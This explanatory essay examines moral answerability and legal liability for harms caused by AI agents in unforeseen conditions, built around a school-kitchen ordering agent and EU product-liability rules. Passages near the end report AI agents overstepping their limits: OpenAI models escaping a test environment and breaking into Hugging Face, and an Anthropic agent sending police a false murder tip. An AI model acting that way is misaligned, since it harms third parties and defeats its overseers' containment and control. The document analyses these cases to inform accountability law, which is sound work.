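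The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the driver couldn't have foreseen the accident, he had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that the driver had it earlier, when he could check his brakes and choose his speed. Baum and colleagues extend this reply to AI agents. A person who sets an agent's rules, inspects its work and revises the rules has that earlier opportunity every time, so she remains answerable even if she does all of this well.

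Kiener's view explains why the parents would ask the driver, but not a passenger in the lorry, to account for the brakes. A sceptic might say that the driver should speak to them out of ordinary decency, not because of any special kind of responsibility. But the passenger should be kind to them too, so decency doesn't explain the difference.

### A night when everyone was careful

Suppose the software firm has run 10,000 simulated nights, many with failed suppliers, and the agent has never bought anything a pupil was allergic to. A second program checks every order against the list of allergies. Together they have made fewer mistakes than the cooks who used to do the job. The manager has set sensible limits and tested the system with a fake order. On the night of the bankruptcy, the new wholesaler's page plainly lists sesame, but the agent orders the rolls, the second program passes them,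 and a pupil falls ill. Engineers replay the saved page a thousand times, and both programs reject the rolls every time.

Nobody deserves blame for the order or can explain it. On Kiener's account, the manager is still answerable, because she deployed the agent and had a duty to protect pupils with allergies. The parents can ask her what she told the agent, how she tested it and what will change tomorrow. She can answer these questions without knowing why the model chose the rolls. Baum and colleagues stress that people keep their right to an answer even when there is no technical explanation.

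The software firm is answerable too, since its agent ignored instructions that were good enough, but this doesn't halve the manager's responsibility. Kiener gives the example of Carol, whose software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and Dan, who fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car skids only because of the software and the tyres together. Carol and Dan are each responsible for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

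This creates a new difficulty, which Kiener calls responsibility abundance. Engineers, testers, managers and regulators may all have to answer for the same illness. The parents can't question dozens of people, but it would be unfair to pick out a few at random. Baum and colleagues think this is manageable because it only requires deciding who answers first. Kiener suggests that people could also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, had earlier proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. High standing matters because the parents get a proper answer if the caterer's director agrees in advance to face them, whereas the night manager becomes the crumple zone if the director gives her the job.

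Some will say that an answer is a poor substitute for blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* lists the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment, among the main questions still in dispute. Kiener thinks that a fair system of answering would leave no need for further blame unless it uncovered a fault. That is persuasive for the careful night, when blaming anyone would be unjust, but less persuasive as a general claim, because a company can give polite answers after every accident and change very little.

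Strict answerability also covers only the types of harm that people had a duty to guard against, which limits its use in unforeseen environments. Kiener describes the general duty as guarding against the risks normally associated with an activity. An allergic reaction is a normal risk of serving lunch, however strange the events that lead to it. But if the agent buys up all the bread in town and a hospital's patients go without, perhaps nobody who runs a school kitchen had a duty to guard against that. Baum and colleagues allow people to reply that a harm fell outside their role, and here the reply might be fair. The account therefore works well for familiar harms that happen in unforeseen ways, but much less well for kinds of harm that nobody had thought about.

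Even a good answer doesn't settle who should pay. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. The parents may accept everything the manager tells them and still have a hospital bill.

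## Legal liability when the harm was not foreseen

A court can make somebody pay the pupil's hospital bill without deciding who deserves moral blame. In a negligence claim, the court considers whether the defendant took reasonable care, which depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful.

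Suppose the software firm tested the kitchen agent on 10,000 simulated nights, always with the same wholesaler. On the night of the bankruptcy, the agent found a new wholesaler, whose page listed sesame near the bottom. The agent had the school's list of allergies but ordered the rolls anyway, and a pupil spent three days in hospital.

### What a careful firm would have foreseen

Common-law courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact events that led to it. This weakens the defence the firm will raise, that nobody could have foreseen a bankruptcy and a liquidator's website on a Sunday night. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy suffered severe burns. The boy won because burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, even though the explosion was a surprise.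 An allergic reaction is just as obvious a danger of buying food for a school.

The parents also have to show that the firm was careless. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, explains a common American test, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the agent with unfamiliar sellers would have cost €20,000 and that a serious allergic reaction costs €2 million. The firm was then negligent if the chance of such a reaction was above 1 in 100. But it has no figure for *P*, because it never watched the agent deal with a new seller. The parents' expert might say 1 in 50 and the firm's expert 1 in 500, and the court would have little basis for choosing between them.

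Htin warns that courts may then reason in hindsight that, because an accident happened, somebody must have failed to take a precaution. When an ordinary machine fails, an investigator can often find the broken part and ask whether a competent engineer would have expected it to break, but when a neural network fails, even its developers may not find the cause.

### Whether the product was defective

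Under strict liability, the parents don't need a figure for *P*. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is in many places liable for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Product liability is less strict because the product has to be defective.

Europe's new rules are in the Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The firm's 10,000 tests don't establish whether its agent meets that standard. People are surely entitled to expect an agent that has a list of allergies to use that list with any seller. A warning that the agent "may choose unsuitable products" wouldn't protect the firm from liability either,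 since a manufacturer can't escape it just by listing every conceivable side effect.

Foreseeability still matters, because courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. Buying from a second wholesaler is a foreseeable use of an ordering agent, while buying medicines for a hospital may not be. If the new wholesaler's page had not mentioned sesame, a careful cook would have made the same mistake, so the agent might not be defective. The parents would then do better to sue the baker for selling badly labelled bread.

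### What changes for software

The Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the school's computer or in the cloud, but free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The software firm is the manufacturer. The caterer would be one too if it sold the agent under its own name, and the developer of the underlying language model could be liable for a defective component. A court can make any liable party pay the full amount. The parties may divide the cost among themselves by contract, but no clause can reduce what they owe the pupil.

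Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including updates and machine learning. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates. The European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. In Matthias's example, a robot dog learns to gallop and runs into a child. The manufacturer would probably have to pay, even if nobody is to blame for the gallop.

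The kitchen agent has been in use for a year, so the 1985 rules would still apply to it. However, a product counts as new if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially, so a major update after 9 December could bring the agent under the new rules.

The parents still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect if

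- the firm fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Another presumption, particularly well suited to AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The parents then only have to show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely, without explaining how the model works. A claimant with no evidence that the link is likely would lose, although Htin describes the rule as though complexity alone were enough for the court to presume the link. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

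The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and adds that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses caused by its own AI agent. The school that was tied to a three-month contract would get nothing under these rules, both because its loss was purely financial and because only natural persons (human beings) can claim for their own damage.

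### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can still avoid liability under the development risk defence by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the firm knew. While the firm controls the product, it can't rely only on what people knew on the day of sale.

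The defence should fail in the sesame case. Nobody had discovered the defect, but anybody could have done so by showing the agent an unfamiliar seller. Researchers had already published evidence that agents often fail when conditions change. Singh and colleagues, for example, showed this by making hidden changes to office tasks.

The defence is stronger if the firm did run such tests and engineers can't reproduce the mistake in a thousand attempts. The outcome may then depend on how the court defines the defect. It could define it narrowly, as the failure with this particular page, which perhaps nobody could have found, or broadly, as the agent's well-known tendency to make rare, unpredictable mistakes. The broad definition fits the lawmakers' remark about unexpected behaviour better, but it would make the defence almost useless for language models. Courts will have to decide how far to apply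 the broad definition.

The answer may also depend on the country. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland plans to exclude the defence, while Germany's draft keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Sweden and Finland have also dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulty of proof, which should help claimants. In June 2026, thirteen of the 27 member states had made no significant progress towards adopting the rules. Germany has since adopted them, and its new law covers apps and AI from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

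### The directive that Europe withdrew

The Product Liability Directive deals mainly with companies that make or supply products. A caterer that only uses an agent normally falls outside it, so the parents would have to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, through disclosure of evidence and a presumption about causation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law.

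In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer is liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act sets rules for companies without giving injured people a right to compensation. The charger comparison is also imperfect, because the new Product Liability Directive already covers injuries from defective software. Europe did, however, lose help for people with claims against users of AI.

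### Duties to record, report and explain

The AI Act can still help a claimant by producing evidence. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk:

- The provider must build the system to log events automatically. Providers and deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
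- The provider must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died.
- Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties on logs and deployers, like Article 14, have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The articles on incidents and explanations are in other chapters, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before then. Enforcement of other parts of the Act, including new transparency rules, began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026).

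Even if the kitchen agent were high-risk, which it probably isn't, an investigator would get only some of the records they need.

| Record | What it would show | Would the AI Act's duties yield it? |
|---|---|---|
| The web page as the agent received it | Whether the page listed sesame | Perhaps, since the Act requires logs of events but not expressly of every input |
| The agent's actions and their times | When somebody could still have cancelled | Probably, from the logs |
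| The model version and instructions | Whether engineers can replay the night | Partly, from the technical documentation |
| Results of earlier tests | Whether anyone tried an unfamiliar seller | Yes, but the documentation goes to authorities, not to parents |
| The manager's screen that night | Whether she had a fair chance to notice | Not expressly |
| The cause of the model's choice | Why it ordered these rolls | No |

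Article 86 wouldn't fill these gaps, because the agent's decision was about bread and the article covers decisions about people in listed areas, such as a refused loan. The logs may also be gone by the time the parents sue, since they have three years to do so under the Product Liability Directive and a firm could lawfully delete its logs after six months. A court may presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires, but no law seems to require one in the kitchen agent.

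Logs are also useful only if somebody reads them. Kahn reports that an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company told the governments involved about these incidents only months later, apparently because it had just found them in its logs. A duty to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it does little if nobody notices the incident.

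### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

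The case was still on appeal in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million on these figures. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

The driver was distracted, like the operator in Tempe, but the jury also blamed the manufacturer. The verdict, if it survives, supports the view that a careless overseer doesn't excuse a company. It is less relevant to unforeseen environments, because it is easy to foresee that drivers will look at their phones.

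### Lawsuits over software agents

No court seems to have ruled yet on harm caused by a software agent that acted without a user's instruction. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* mentions an earlier decision, but that decision concerned agents working on behalf of people. The cases to watch concern the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New Vision's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the models' escape from the test environment as a scenario the developers had not anticipated.

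In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), several states complain that OpenAI had not confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated. This is a strong argument about negligence because it doesn't require OpenAI to have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. A developer should check that its containment works even if it can't predict what a system would do after escaping.

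Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California computer-crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. The knowledge requirement is an obstacle for the suit if the agents surprised their developers, but Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The suit also cites a new state law that bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That law rules out the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap, but a company can still argue that it took care or couldn't have foreseen the harm.

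OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California then brought its own case, and OpenAI complained that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Federal law is also unclear. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the main federal hacking statute applies to a company whose agent acted without direct human instruction.

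### An overseer who cannot oversee

Htin argues that lawmakers demand human oversight without ensuring that people can provide it. He cites an experiment in which every participant followed a robot during a simulated fire instead of taking a marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. He also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor their instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. If the law requires a task that people can't reliably perform, overseers may breach their duty simply by taking the job. They then absorb liability as a "liability sponge", a concept much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

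The AI Act does require overseers to have training and authority, but a deployer can meet that requirement without showing that its overseers catch mistakes. Anthropic's professional testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. Under Htin's formula, victims may also get no compensation if nobody could have checked the system's output, because the burden *B* of checking it is then practically infinite and the overseer wasn't negligent.

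He replies that the deployer should be responsible for how the job is designed. A hospital or caterer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee a high-risk system without giving them practice with failures and suitable tools, such as a warning when a case lies outside the training data. In the school kitchen, the question would be whether the caterer gave the manager a screen that showed when a seller was new, rather than whether she should have noticed the new seller herself.

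Htin would also presume a developer negligent when its system causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. One developer can usually add a warning more cheaply than all its customers can manage without one. The exception weakens the proposal, because a firm could complete all the paperwork and still test its agent with only one wholesaler.

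### Testing under changed conditions

A specific duty to test under changed conditions would address that weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but those results were poor evidence of how it would perform at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

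Courts could enforce such a duty without expecting firms to predict the future. They could ask whether the firm's tests had varied the seller, the prices, the page layout and the people giving instructions, and whether someone outside the development team had chosen some of these changes. Firms would still miss some surprises, and Gardhouse and colleagues stress that making agents robust is difficult in practice. But a firm that had tested its agent only under ordinary conditions could no longer claim to have taken reasonable care.

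Htin also wants deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once an unforeseeable risk had appeared there often enough, it would count as known, and developers who ignored it would be negligent. This would help a school whose agent mistakes a liquidator for a wholesaler only if others had already reported the same mistake.

### Who pays for the first accident?

The strongest argument for strict liability is that negligence law may give nothing to the victim of the first accident. Porcaro (2026) proposes applying to advanced AI the American rule for activities so dangerous that no amount of care makes them safe, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc's report on the European debate.

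Htin objects that strict liability for unforeseeable risks discourages innovation, could stifle open-source development, and suits products that stay the same better than models that change after sale. The last objection is weaker in Europe, where manufacturers remain liable for software they control. The objection about innovation is partly right, because a firm can't take a specific precaution against a risk it can't imagine. But strict liability still gives the firm a reason to limit how much an agent can spend, sell it to fewer customers, or look harder for unknown faults. Porcaro's rule seems reasonable for a model that can hack into other companies, but excessive for one that buys bread.

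Insurance could spread the cost. Htin expects insurers to reward precautions through lower premiums, so a firm would pay for a €20,000 test if it saved more than that in premiums. Insurers also see claims from many companies and may notice patterns that a single company would miss. But they have no claims history for a new kind of accident. They also rely on accidents happening separately, whereas an agent running in 200 kitchens could make the same mistake in all of them on the same night.

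The Directive lets countries set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people harmed by defects for which no one is liable. A country that keeps the development risk defence could have manufacturers pay into a fund, and the first pupil's parents could claim the hospital bill from it.
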